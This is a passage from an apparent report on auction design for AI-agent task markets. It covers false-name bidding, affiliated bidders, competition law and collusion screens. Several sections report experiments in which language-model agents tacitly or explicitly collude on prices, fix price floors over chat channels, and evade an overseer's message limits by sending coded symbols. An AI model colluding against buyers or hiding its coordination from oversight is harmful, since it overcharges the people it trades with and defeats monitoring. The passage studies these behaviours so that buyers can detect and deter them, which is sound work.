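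As a result, the buyer sometimes hires the wrong agent or nobody. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that if the buyer keeps one rule for T auctions, its worst-case loss compared with honest second-price bidding grows roughly as T^(3/4). If it uses a random rule first and then switches to the second-price rule, the loss grows only as √T. For 10,000 auctions, these expressions equal 1,000 and 100, although the actual losses also depend on other factors. The buyer has to fix the date of the switch in advance, or agents could try to influence it with their bids.

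Even then, owners can interfere with what other agents learn. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that in a second-price sale, the bidder with the highest value can pay the other bidders small amounts so that their agents learn to bid zero. In a task auction, the cheapest provider could similarly pay its rivals so that their agents learn to ask for the highest price the buyer allows.

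### Learned bidding in multi-step jobs

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* tested learning agents on jobs that take several steps. The winner of each auction buys the unfinished job, does some work on it and sells it to the next agent. The agent that completes the job collects the reward. The language models that did the work stayed the same throughout, but each agent had a small neural network that learned what the job was worth to it and what fraction of that value to bid. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the fraction under the first-price rule:

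- **Mirror descent** lowers the fraction after a win and raises it after a loss. An agent that bid 80 cents for a job worth $1 might bid 72 cents after winning or 88 cents after losing.
- **Thompson sampling** keeps a range of guesses about the lowest bid that would win, and picks one of them at random.
- **The Bayes-optimal method** uses the same guesses but makes the bid with the highest expected profit.
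- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)**, a general method for learning from rewards, favors bids that earn more than the agent's recent average profit.

The learning methods' success depended heavily on competition. In a simulated translation job with only one agent for each step, the sole buyer learned to bid almost nothing, so the agents before it couldn't cover their costs and the market collapsed. Only mirror descent and PPO kept the market working reliably with two agents per step, but all the methods did with four.

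In a harder test, agents bought documents from different sources and used them to answer questions. With the same language models, they succeeded 73.4% of the time with mirror descent but only 40.0% with PPO. PPO did badly because profits shrank as competition increased. If an agent that usually made 20 cents raised its bid and won with a profit of 10 cents, PPO treated the result as worse than usual and lowered the next bid. PPO did well on a set of mathematics problems, though. A platform that certifies an agent should therefore test its bidding software along with its language model.

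The agents learned how far to shade their bids only under the first-price rule. Under the two second-price rules, the researchers made every agent bid its full estimate of the job's value. The results for those rules show how well the market works if agents bid honestly, but not whether they would learn to do so. Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations suggest that some would not. To test this, the researchers would have to let agents using each of the four methods choose how far to shade their bids under every rule.

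## When one provider enters several bidders

Truthful rules protect a buyer from an agent that lies on its own, but much less from a provider that controls several agents, because the provider can coordinate their bids.

### Keeping the runner-up out

Suppose A and C belong to the same provider, and the buyer uses Porter's outcome-based rule. The highest losing surplus sets the winner's terms, and it is normally C's. If the provider keeps C out of the auction, B's surplus sets the terms instead.

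| | C bids | C stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Best losing surplus | $6.50 | $4.00 |
| A receives if it succeeds | $3.50 | $6.00 |
| A pays if it fails | $6.50 | $4.00 |
| A's expected profit | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Buyer's gain | $6.50 | $4.00 |

As under the second-price rule, the buyer pays $2.50 more per job when C is absent, even though A reports honestly. All of the extra money goes to the provider, and C gives up nothing because it would have lost anyway.

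An agent acting alone can't change the best losing surplus, but a provider that controls the top two agents can. If the provider owned A and B instead, keeping B out would change nothing, because C would still have the best losing surplus.

Paying the winner its own price, as in a first-price auction, doesn't help. A could ask for up to $2.49 against C, but up to $4.99 if its only rival is B. Marshall and Marx showed in *Bidder collusion* (2006) that cartels that can't control their members' bids can end all competition among those members in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones. Cartels that do control the bids can end it in both, and a common owner already has that control.

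A reserve limits the damage. If the buyer rejects any bid that offers a surplus below $6, and uses $6 when no losing bid offers more, A's expected profit falls from $3 to $1. But when only B is available, the buyer gets nothing, although B would have produced a surplus of $4.

### Losing bidders that win together

Bidders who coordinate their lies can do more harm when an auction covers several items. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom argue that sellers rarely use the VCG payment rule partly because even losing bidders can profit from colluding.

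In their example, a government sells two radio licenses. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and has no use for a single license. Two smaller bidders would each pay $0.5 billion for one license, so they should lose. But if each of them bids $2 billion, they win a license each and pay nothing. Each small bidder pays only what its presence costs the others, which is zero because the other small bidder's $2 billion bid already matches the large bidder's.

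The lie is risky for separate firms. If one bids $2 billion and the other bids honestly, the liar wins its license but pays $1.5 billion for it, while the honest firm gets the other license for nothing. A single owner behind both bidders avoids this risk because it controls both bids.

### One provider under two names

An owner can do this with a single agent by registering it twice. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) call a bid under a fictitious identity a false-name bid. They point out that false-name bids are easier to arrange than collusion because a new e-mail address costs almost nothing.

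Their example is a sale, but it also applies to tasks. Suppose a buyer needs two tasks done. Provider S can do each for $3. Its rival T offers only to do both together, for $8, perhaps because most of its cost comes from reading the code, which it has to do only once.

- **One name.** S wins both tasks. Without S, the work would cost $8, so S receives $8 and makes $2.
- **Two names.** One name bids $3 for the first task only, and the other bids $3 for the second task only. Without either name, the buyer would have to hire T for $8. Each name therefore receives $8 minus the other's $3, or $5. S receives $10 in total and makes $4.

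S can also combine false names with lies about its costs. Suppose each task really costs it $5. T should then win, and the buyer would pay T $10. But if S enters under two names that each ask for $0, each name receives $8. S collects $16 for work that costs it $10.

S gains by splitting because T's offer is all-or-nothing. If T also offered to do either task alone for $4, S would receive $8 in total whether it bid under one name or two. Yokoo and colleagues proved that a bidder can't gain by using false names under VCG payments if a new bidder never adds more value when other bidders are present than when they are absent. The original example breaks this condition because S's second name saves the buyer nothing when T is the only other bidder, but saves $2 when S's first name is also bidding.

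Ausubel and Milgrom reached a similar conclusion about losing bidders who lie together. Neither problem arises if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, but a single bidder that wants a package can be enough to cause both. Even when every bidder meets this condition, A's owner can still keep C out, because that works even with one task.

A provider can also gain by bidding under several names when the buyer needs tasks done together. In the earlier example of two tasks worth $3 together and nothing apart, an agent that could do both at no cost would receive $3 if it bid under one name and $6 if it bid under two.

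VCG payments can also discourage useful mergers. If S's two names were separate companies, they would make $4 between them. If they merged, they would make $2 plus whatever the merger saved, so they would merge only if it saved more than $2.

### What it costs to resist false names

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no rule for auctions of this kind can always pick the efficient result and also make honest bidding under a single name every bidder's best choice. The example with S and T shows why:

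1. Suppose the two names are separate specialists. The first could have a cost of $4.99 and the pair would still be cheaper than T, so an efficient rule has to hire it and pay it at least $4.99.
2. A truthful rule can't pay it less for reporting $3, or it would report $4.99. The same goes for the second specialist, so together they receive at least $9.98.
3. If one provider can do both tasks for $3 each, the rule must pay it at least $9.98 too, or it would split into two names.
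4. Now suppose a provider's true cost is $4.50 per task, or $9 in total. T should win at $8. But the provider can claim a cost of $3 per task, collect at least $9.98 and make a profit.

So the buyer has to give something up. The simplest solution is to auction both tasks as one package. S then receives $8 however many names it bids under. But two independent specialists with costs of $3 each can't bid unless they find each other and form a team, so the work may go to T at a cost of $8 instead of $6.

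*Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), by the same three researchers, proposes a less drastic rule. Under it, a bidder always does best by bidding honestly under a single name. In simulations, the rule produced more value than always selling everything in one bundle, though it doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome.

A first-price rule also removes the gain in this example, because S receives the total it asks for however many names it bids under. But the buyer then has to accept shading, and a provider that owns the two best agents can still keep one out of the bidding.

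### Losing bids for show

If the owner keeps C out, the buyer receives one fewer bid and might notice. The owner can avoid this by entering C with a reported cost of $6. C's reported surplus is then $3.50, so B is still the best loser and A still makes $3. The buyer sees three bids, which would satisfy a rule requiring at least three.

Extra bids can also insure a provider against a strong rival. Suppose the owner of A registers it twice under the first-price rule, once asking for $2.20 and once for $4.90. If a strong independent rival like C bids, the low bid beats it. If the only rival is B, A's two bids take first and second place. The low bid then withdraws, and the high bid gets the job for $2.70 more. The buyer can prevent this by requiring a deposit larger than the gap between the winning bid and the next one, which the winner forfeits if it withdraws.

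Public buyers know this risk. In *BTA Baltic Insurance Company* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such a withdrawal might be evidence of a plan to win with the group's more expensive bid. Loyens & Loeff's *No automatic exclusion* argues that under Belgian law, a winner that refuses the contract may owe the buyer compensation, possibly including the net benefit the buyer expected from it.

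### Bidders that share bidding software

Several owners can also hand their bidding to the same company. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in repeated second-price auctions for advertising space. Its model covers both separate advertisers that use one bidding service and a single advertiser with several campaigns. In each auction, the group member with the highest value bids, and the others bid zero.

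The bidders adjust their bids by mirror descent. Each tries to win as much value as it can without paying more in total than its winnings are worth, so it bids more than an item is worth to it and uses profits on cheap items to cover losses on expensive ones. In one simulation, four similar bidders competed with outsiders for items worth up to 1. They lost a combined 0.077 per auction when they bid independently and made 0.302 when they coordinated. With values drawn from the prices in real advertising auctions, coordination raised four bidders' combined profit from −0.040 to 0.155.

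Agents that bid for profit would gain less from bidding together, because they wouldn't overbid against each other in the first place. With the same distributions as in the first simulation, four honest bidders would make about 0.13 per auction bidding independently and 0.33 bidding together. This is still a large gain, though it assumes that the outsiders don't change their bids in response.

The software in this study didn't learn to collude. Its designers told it which member should bid. A service that bids for many providers in a task auction could do the same by entering only the agent with the lowest cost for each job. The buyer should therefore ask who sets each agent's bids as well as who owns it. (Separately owned agents that bid alike because they run on the same model are a different problem.)

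### How the law treats affiliated bidders

Competition law does little to stop one owner from entering several bidders. The French competition authority used to fine companies in the same group that secretly prepared their bids together. Several meat companies in the Ovimpex group, which had submitted supposedly independent bids between 2013 and 2016 to supply food for charities, agreed to a settlement. But in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Specializuotas transportas*, a case about a Lithuanian tender, that companies in one group form a single undertaking, so coordinating their bids doesn't break the ban on agreements between competitors. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Responses to calls for tenders by subsidiaries of the same group* (2020), the authority then dropped the charges against the Ovimpex companies, despite the signed settlement.

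US law has a similar doctrine. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing agreements. The Court didn't decide how the doctrine applies to partly owned subsidiaries.

Both doctrines cover companies under one owner. Independent providers that let a shared service decide which of them will bid could still be making an illegal agreement.

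Procurement law is stricter about bids that only look independent, but the EU's Court of Justice doesn't allow buyers to assume that linked companies have colluded. *Assitur* (2009) concerned an Italian law that barred linked companies from competing for the same public works contract. The case arose because two linked companies, SDA and Poste Italiane, had both entered a tender for services. According to Lexgo's *Combating collusion between tenderers*, the Court found the ban disproportionate because it gave companies no chance to prove that they hadn't colluded.

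Under *Specializuotas transportas*, linked bidders don't have to disclose their connection unless the buyer requires it in the tender documents, according to Clyde & Co's *Dealing with intra group multiple bidders in procurement*.

The BTA Baltic case extended the ban on automatic exclusion to the end of the procedure. Latvia's Ministry of Justice had chosen one insurer, which then declined the contract. The next-best bidder belonged to the same group but said it had prepared its bid independently. Latvian law required the ministry to cancel the tender anyway. The Court of Justice ruled against this requirement, partly because both bids were now public, which would make it easier to collude in a new tender.

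If the buyer finds that the link influenced the bids, it can exclude them. A Bavarian trader submitted two bids for the same bus contract, one for himself and one for a bus company he wholly owned. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that there could be no agreement between the trader and the company, because one person made the decisions for both. But it also held that the principle of equal treatment could rule out both bids, since they weren't independent. In January 2023 a Bavarian court upheld the exclusion. Luther, the law firm that represented the winning rival, advises affiliated companies to separate the staff and systems that prepare their bids, so that they can prove their independence later (*BayObLG implements the ECJ's landmark decision on parallel participation of bidders*, 2023).

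Providers could separate agents in a similar way, with different logs and no shared memory. This would be weak proof of independence, because an owner can instruct C to skip any job that suits A without the two agents ever communicating. The platform would have to see the instructions too. The law is unlikely to stop a provider from openly entering only its best agent, since any company with two teams might do the same.

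### What the buyer can require

A private platform can set stricter terms than the law does. Its rules have to be effective against owners who hide that they control several bidders, without driving away providers whose agents do different work, such as one for code and one for research.

| Requirement | Owner that hides its links | Provider with different agents |
|---|---|---|
| One bid per owner | Enters the other agents under other names | Has to decide which agent suits each job |
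| Disclosure of ownership | Can lie, but risks a penalty | Can enter every agent at little cost |
| Verified identities | Needs more companies, or people who will lend their names | Pays for the checks |
| Entry fee for each bid | Stops splitting if the fee exceeds the gain | Pays for every agent it enters |
| Payments that treat the group as one bidder | Avoids them if the buyer doesn't know of the link | Can enter every agent but receives one bidder's payment |

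Allowing only one bid per owner wouldn't have saved the buyer anything in the first example. The provider would comply with the rule by entering A and leaving C out, and would still make its $3. The rule does stop S from splitting, provided that one bid can cover several tasks and use several agents.

Treating the group as one bidder has the same effect on payments. The buyer calculates what it would have gained without any of the provider's agents, rather than without each one in turn. S then receives $8 whether it bids under one name or two. A's provider still makes $3, but it no longer has a reason to hide C or misstate C's cost. The buyer therefore sees an honest bid from C and can hire C if A drops out.

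An owner has good reason to disclose a link between agents that compete for the same task. For A and C, being treated as a group raises the owner's profit from $0.50 to $3. An owner will prefer to hide the link when its agents do different parts of one job, as S's two names do, because disclosure costs it $2. The buyer should therefore look hardest for hidden links in auctions for jobs with several parts.

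A disclosure rule needs a penalty to be effective. If S gains $2 per job by hiding its link and the platform has a 5% chance of discovering it each time, hiding the link loses S money on average only if the penalty is above $40. The platform could take the penalty from a deposit. It could also look for signs of common control in the bids.

Verified identities would make false names harder to create, but the Bavarian trader and his company both had real legal identities. The platform would need to know who ultimately owns and controls each bidder, and even then an owner could pay someone else to register an agent.

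Entry fees are the crudest of these tools. A per-job fee must exceed $2 for each extra name to stop S from splitting, but an honest agent like A may expect to make only 50 cents on a job. A one-time registration fee is easier to afford but deters less, because S would recover a $20 fee in ten jobs. Fees also give the owner of A and C another reason to leave C out.

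## Tacit collusion among agents that run on the same or similar models

Agents with different owners have nobody to tell them which one should stay out of an auction, but they may still keep prices high if each has learned that undercutting starts a price war. This is tacit collusion. It may be easier for agents that run on the same base model, since they would probably respond to each other in similar ways.

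### High prices with and without a threat

Suppose two agents bid for the same kind of job every hour under a first-price rule. Each has a cost of $2 and asks for $6, so they win equally often and each makes an average of $2 per auction. If one asks for $5.90 instead, it is certain to win and makes $3.90.

If the rival keeps asking for $6, undercutting is profitable every time, and the price had stayed at $6 only because neither agent had tried a lower one. If the rival instead cuts its price to $2 for good, the undercutter gains $1.90 once and then loses $2 in every later auction. The buyer pays $6 in both cases until one agent undercuts, but the agents are colluding only if the rival would retaliate.

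Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derived how patient agents must be for such a threat to work. Let D be the profit from undercutting, K the profit from keeping to the high price and N the profit under competition. Each agent must value a dollar earned in the next auction at no less than this fraction of a dollar earned now:

(D − K) / (D − K + ρ(K − N))

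Here ρ is the chance that the rival notices the undercut. In the example, the fraction is 0.49 if the rival always notices and 0.66 if it notices half the time. With five agents sharing the jobs, K falls to 80 cents and the fraction rises to 0.79, even if the others always notice.

An agent that bids every hour should easily be patient enough, but it also has to remember earlier auctions and distinguish an undercut from a tie it lost by chance.

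High prices can have other causes. Like some Q-learning agents, the bidding agents may not have explored enough to find out that lower bids are more profitable. They may make the same mistake, such as overestimating the cost of a job. Or they may read the same job description, reason in the same way and add the same markup. An agent that asked for less would not face retaliation in any of these cases.

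Keppo and colleagues defend measuring collusion by prices alone, arguing that high prices harm customers whatever their cause and that nobody can reliably inspect a language model's reasoning. That is a good argument for measuring the harm, but the buyer also needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. A newcomer that bids less will take work from agents that overprice by mistake, but agents that retaliate against low bids may drive it away.

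### Forcing an agent to undercut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly for retaliation. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compare what its rival does in the copy and the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and the test forces one down to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 in the next period has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1.

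Sellers respond to a rival's price cut to some extent even under normal competition. In the market that Tran and Yu used, a seller that cared only about its current profit would follow a rival's cut with one 0.29 to 0.44 times as large. They therefore conclude that a response is punishment only if it is larger than this and the rival's cut is unprofitable. To check the test, they told agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer any cut with a period of competitive pricing. These agents responded by 1.72 times the size of the cut, and the cut lost money.

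### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market where the cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them. The agents learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and both later returned to the high price. Tran and Yu repeated the experiment with their own test and measured a response of 1.3.

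Q-learning agents need long training in a market before they can do this, which makes them impractical for most firms. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore put two GPT-4 agents in the same market without any training. The agents could see past prices and leave notes for their next turn, but could not communicate. Their instructions were to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the kind of rival they faced.

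In 21 runs of 300 periods each, prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts that Fish and colleagues tried. The agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist would when the prompt repeated the goal of profit. Prices and profits were lower when the prompt included the fact that a lower price usually sells more.

Fish and colleagues also restarted the runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, so avoiding price wars seems to be part of the explanation. The researchers found similar results in first-price auctions, where Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning agents had also colluded.

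As evidence of punishment, Fish and colleagues showed that an agent tended to charge less after its rival had charged less. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent they had told to care only about current profit, which therefore had no reason to punish anyone. So the correlation can't show that punishment kept prices high in Fish's experiment, though the high prices themselves are well established.

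### What reinforcement learning teaches

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, mainly the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. What the copies did depended on the rival they had trained against:

- **A copy of itself.** The model learned to add a fixed markup that was close to the competitive one. It ignored its rival's price.
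- **A rival that repeated the model's last price.** The model learned to charge about the monopoly price. When two copies met, each charged twice its cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Neither responded when the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut paid.
- **A rival that often undercut it.** The model learned to match the cuts. Two copies again charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but now each matched a 10% cut in full, and the cut lost money.

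A buyer who looked only at prices and profits couldn't tell the last two pairs apart. Enforcement was also weak. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. In two of the nine runs, the copies undercut each other until their prices were at or below cost.

No language model learned on its own to start the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, although doing so would have been profitable. The models almost never tried it during training. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

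The third kind of training could plausibly lead to unintended collusion in a task auction. A developer might train a bidding model against aggressive rivals and sell it to several providers, whose agents would then meet in the same auctions and match each other's bids.

Of nine pricing agents that were prompted but not trained, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Several others wrote about price wars in their notes but never started one.

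### Sellers that can send messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, July 2025) reports an experiment in which five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded in a double auction, where both sides submit bids. Each seller had a cost of $80 per lot of metal, each buyer valued a lot at $100, and each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The researchers varied whether sellers could message each other, whether an overseer read the messages, and whether a chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor profit margins.

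| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Pressure had by far the largest effect on prices, and oversight barely offset it. But the chief executive's message also said that management was tracking each seller's average price, so the sellers may have just been following instructions.

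Messages made the sellers' asking prices higher and more alike, but the difference in average trade price was small enough to be due to chance. The sellers also didn't profit from the messages, whereas a successful cartel would have raised its members' profits. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that they sold about 80 of a possible 150 lots without messages, 43 with messages and 23 with messages and pressure.

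The benchmark is also debatable. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would have balanced supply and demand.

When the overseer judged the messages clearly collusive, it limited them to five characters. Some sellers then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, apparently to suggest a price change. This is no longer tacit collusion, because the sellers were trying to reach an agreement.

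Other experiments with open channels found the same behavior. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to set price floors in a simulated auction, and quotes one agent's proposal to "set all asks at 63 next cycle". Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 case in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs, where models colluded through the communication channels available to them.

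### Bidding games with a cooperative prompt

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that bid repeatedly for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays its bid. With two identical agents, the competitive bid is 0.50 and each makes a profit of 0.50. If both bid 0.10, they still receive the same shares, but each makes a profit of 0.90.

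The agents learned to bid low together, but they had been told in the prompt that this would benefit them all. They had also been told to signal their willingness to cooperate, match low bids, and punish a rival that took advantage. An agent bid competitively when it was told to maximize its profit in the current round.

In a related game, where two agents choose how much to produce, Yao and colleagues forced one agent to break a cooperative pattern. The other agent retaliated, then resumed cooperating once the first had cut its output. The first agent gained about 3.5 by cheating for one round and would have lost about the same in a round of retaliation, so it would not have gained by cheating for longer. The agents' strategies therefore meet the definition of collusion, but the agents may only have been following instructions. Cooperation weakened towards the last round, when little time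 was left for punishment.

### What a shared model adds

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of identical and mixed models. Lee put four sellers in a market like Calvano's and had each run on an inexpensive model from one of four developers, with little or no reasoning before it answered. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods, with no communication between sellers, and scored the results on a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for monopoly profits.

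Markets with four identical sellers scored 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and −15% for GPT. The GPT score was low because prices in most of those markets drifted above what a monopolist would charge. The table compares the mixed markets with the average for the same models in identical-seller markets.

| Mixed market | Score | Average of the same-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
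| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −11% | 4% |
| One seller of each | 2% | 40% |

Overall, mixed markets scored 31% and same-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were present mattered more than whether they were the same. Only the market with one seller of each model looked clearly more competitive than the same-model average, and that result is uncertain after correcting for the number of comparisons. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) also found that, in a game where sellers chose quantities, pairs running models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs running the same model.

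A shared model gives sellers a common starting point. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, above the monopoly price of about 2.05, and the sellers made less than half of the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they had all made the same mistake.

Even when prices were profitable, sellers rarely responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers did so only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. A seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period for as long as the others held theirs. Lee didn't force any seller to undercut, so these rates cover only the cuts that sellers chose to make. They suggest that many of the high prices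 lasted because no seller undercut them, in which case they weren't collusive in the strict sense.

Keppo and colleagues used pairs of agents based on an open DeepSeek model to study other differences between sellers. Two identical agents with the same instructions settled on prices 22% above the competitive level.

| Difference between the two agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
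| None | 22% |
| One uses a smaller model | 21% |
| One cares only about current profit | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One is a Q-learning agent | 2 to 8% |

A difference in size barely mattered because the smaller model followed the larger one's price, but a difference in goals or information mattered much more. Two providers that run the same model with different instructions and data may therefore compete more than two that run different models with the same instructions and data.

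Agents might also behave differently if they knew they were bidding against copies of themselves. In the earlier example, an agent that bids $5.90 while its rival bids $6 makes $3.90. But if it expects a copy to reason the same way and also bid $5.90, it expects to make only $1.95, less than the $2 it makes at the higher price. It would then have no reason to undercut, even without any threat of punishment. A test that forces one agent to cut its price and looks for retaliation would miss this, because a copy that believed it would always choose the same price as its rival might not respond to the cut.

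Neither Fish and colleagues nor Lee told the agents which models their rivals used, so their results don't depend on this kind of reasoning. In *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, Cao and Hu (2026) theoretically analyze a different route to collusion, in which two sellers take advice from the same pre-trained model. If the model has a general tendency to recommend high prices, both sellers inherit it.

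### The case for skepticism

Short runs may explain some findings of collusion. The consultancy Keystone repeated Fish's experiment with more periods and two newer models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and found no sustained collusion. The o3-mini agents took 500 to 700 periods to reach the competitive price, so a run of 300 might have ended while prices were still falling. However, Keystone's test was small, and a later revision of Fish's paper reports similar results to the original with GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu used the same model and a similar set-up, but in two of their eight sessions prices were still falling when the run ended at period 100. Keppo's runs could last 1,000 periods but stopped once prices had stayed close together for 100, usually after about 200, so they don't show whether prices would have fallen later.

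The objection that the prompts were suggestive is strong against Yao's experiment and the pressure condition in Agrawal's. It is weaker against Fish's, because its agents had instructions that a real seller might well use. But even in Fish's experiment, a sentence about selling more at a lower price made a clear difference, and the providers in a real auction will write many different prompts.

Most of these markets had between two and five sellers. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These figures understate the gaps because they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. Measured against the competitive price for the actual number of sellers, the gaps are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Five sellers therefore still charged well above the competitive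 level, although they never settled on a common price.

The experiment closest to a task auction, in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, produced results consistent with Keppo's original figures. Language models competed for payouts that a platform posted in repeated Dutch auctions. If the payout in such an auction rises until somebody takes the job, all the bidders gain by waiting. Prices were above the competitive level when there were few bidders, and bidding became competitive as their number grew.

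**Stylized markets.** That is the only procurement auction among these experiments. Fish, Lee and Keppo mainly studied sellers posting prices to many customers, Tran and Yu added a financial market, and Yao's bidders were buyers. Undercutting is less tempting in the pricing games than in a task auction, because the cheapest seller gets only some of the customers instead of the whole job. By Keppo's formula, the four sellers in Lee's market must value the next period's profit at just over half of today's for a threat to deter undercutting. Four agents sharing jobs that pay $6 and cost $2 would have to value it at 0.74 of today's.

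Real tasks also vary in cost, while the sellers in the pricing games had the same cost every period. If an agent asks for $5 after months of asking for $6, its rivals can't easily tell whether it is undercutting them or has found an easier job. They may punish an honest bid or let a real undercut pass, and either mistake makes high prices harder to sustain.

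## Screening bids for signs of collusion

If five agents ask for almost the same price, the buyer has to work out whether they are colluding, running on the same model or facing the same costs. A collusion screen is a statistical test that flags bidding patterns unlikely under competition. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari write in *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications* that authorities in the United States and Europe have historically found cartels through members who confessed in return for leniency. Leniency won't uncover tacit collusion, because the bidders have no agreement to confess.

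Agencies in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland, the UK and the US now also run algorithms over bids for public contracts, as Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) report in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*. A platform for AI agents could do the same in five steps:

1. **Assemble the records.** The platform collects every bid, including the losing ones, along with the bidders' identities, estimates of their costs, and the outcome.
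2. **Model competitive bids.** It predicts what each agent would ask for if it were competing, given the task, its own costs and its rivals.
3. **Test.** It checks whether the actual bids depart from the prediction in a way that collusion could explain.
4. **Correct for the number of tests.** Anyone who tests hundreds of pairs of bidders will find some odd ones by luck.
5. **Rank the flagged cases.** People then look into the cases with the strongest evidence and the most money at stake.

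Outsiders often can't complete the first step because they can't see all the bids. On e-NAM, India's online market for farm produce, the public can't see losing bids. In *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency in Repetitive Simultaneous Ascending Online Auctions*, Das, Sarkar and Jadhav (2026) therefore had to look for coordination mainly in the winning prices. A platform that runs its own auctions already has all the bids and only needs to keep them.

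### Bids that are too alike

The simplest screens flag bids or prices that vary too little. They usually use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose four agents bid $10.00, $10.10, $10.20 and $10.30. The mean is $10.15 and the standard deviation is about $0.13, so the coefficient of variation is about 1.3%. Bids of $8, $10, $11.50 and $13 have a mean of about $10.63 and a standard deviation of about $2.14, so their coefficient of variation is about 20%.

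Whether 1.3% is suspicious depends on the agents' costs. Under the earlier formula for first-price bids, four competing agents' bids should vary three-quarters as much as their costs do. Bids within 30 cents of each other are therefore hard to explain if the agents' costs differ by a few dollars, but competition would produce such bids if all four would spend about the same on the task.

*A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) applies the same measure to one price over time. It studies the price the US military paid for frozen perch in Philadelphia between 1987 and 1989, a period during which a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed.

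| | During the conspiracy | After its collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per pound | $3.54 | $2.97 |
| Variation in price | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Variation in the cost of fresh perch | 15.8% | 22.4% |

The price fell by only 16%, but its coefficient of variation more than quadrupled. Costs also became more variable, but not enough to explain this increase. A cartel may keep its price steady because its members find it difficult to agree on each price change, so they pass on fewer changes in cost.

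Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then searched 279 Louisville gas stations for groups of neighbors with high, steady prices between 1996 and 2002, and found none. They noted that either the stations were competing or the screen had missed collusion. The screen was designed around a single cartel, so these two cases can't establish its error rate.

An older attempt did worse. In the 1970s, a unit of the US Department of Justice spent six years investigating identical bids for government contracts and uncovered no conspiracies.

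### Losing bids that ignore costs

Bids that a cartel's members enter only for show don't need to reflect their costs, so these bids can reveal the cartel. If three losing agents with costs of $3, $4 and $5 are competing, their bids should usually be in that order. If the $5 agent often bids less than the $3 agent, something other than cost is probably determining their bids.

Porter and Zona turned this idea into a test in 1993. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) describes the test as fitting two models to the same auctions, one to predict which firm will bid lowest and the other to predict how all the firms will rank. Under competition, factors such as a firm's location should matter equally in both. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues object that the method is better at proving a conspiracy than at finding one, because the investigator has to know whom to suspect.

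Bajari and Ye's own tests don't require a suspect. They derived two conditions that competitive bids must meet:

- **Conditional independence.** After accounting for all the public information about costs, one firm's bid should not help to predict another's.
- **Exchangeability.** Firms should respond to their rivals' costs and not to their names. If an agent bids less aggressively against one rival than against another with the same costs, it may be cooperating with the first.

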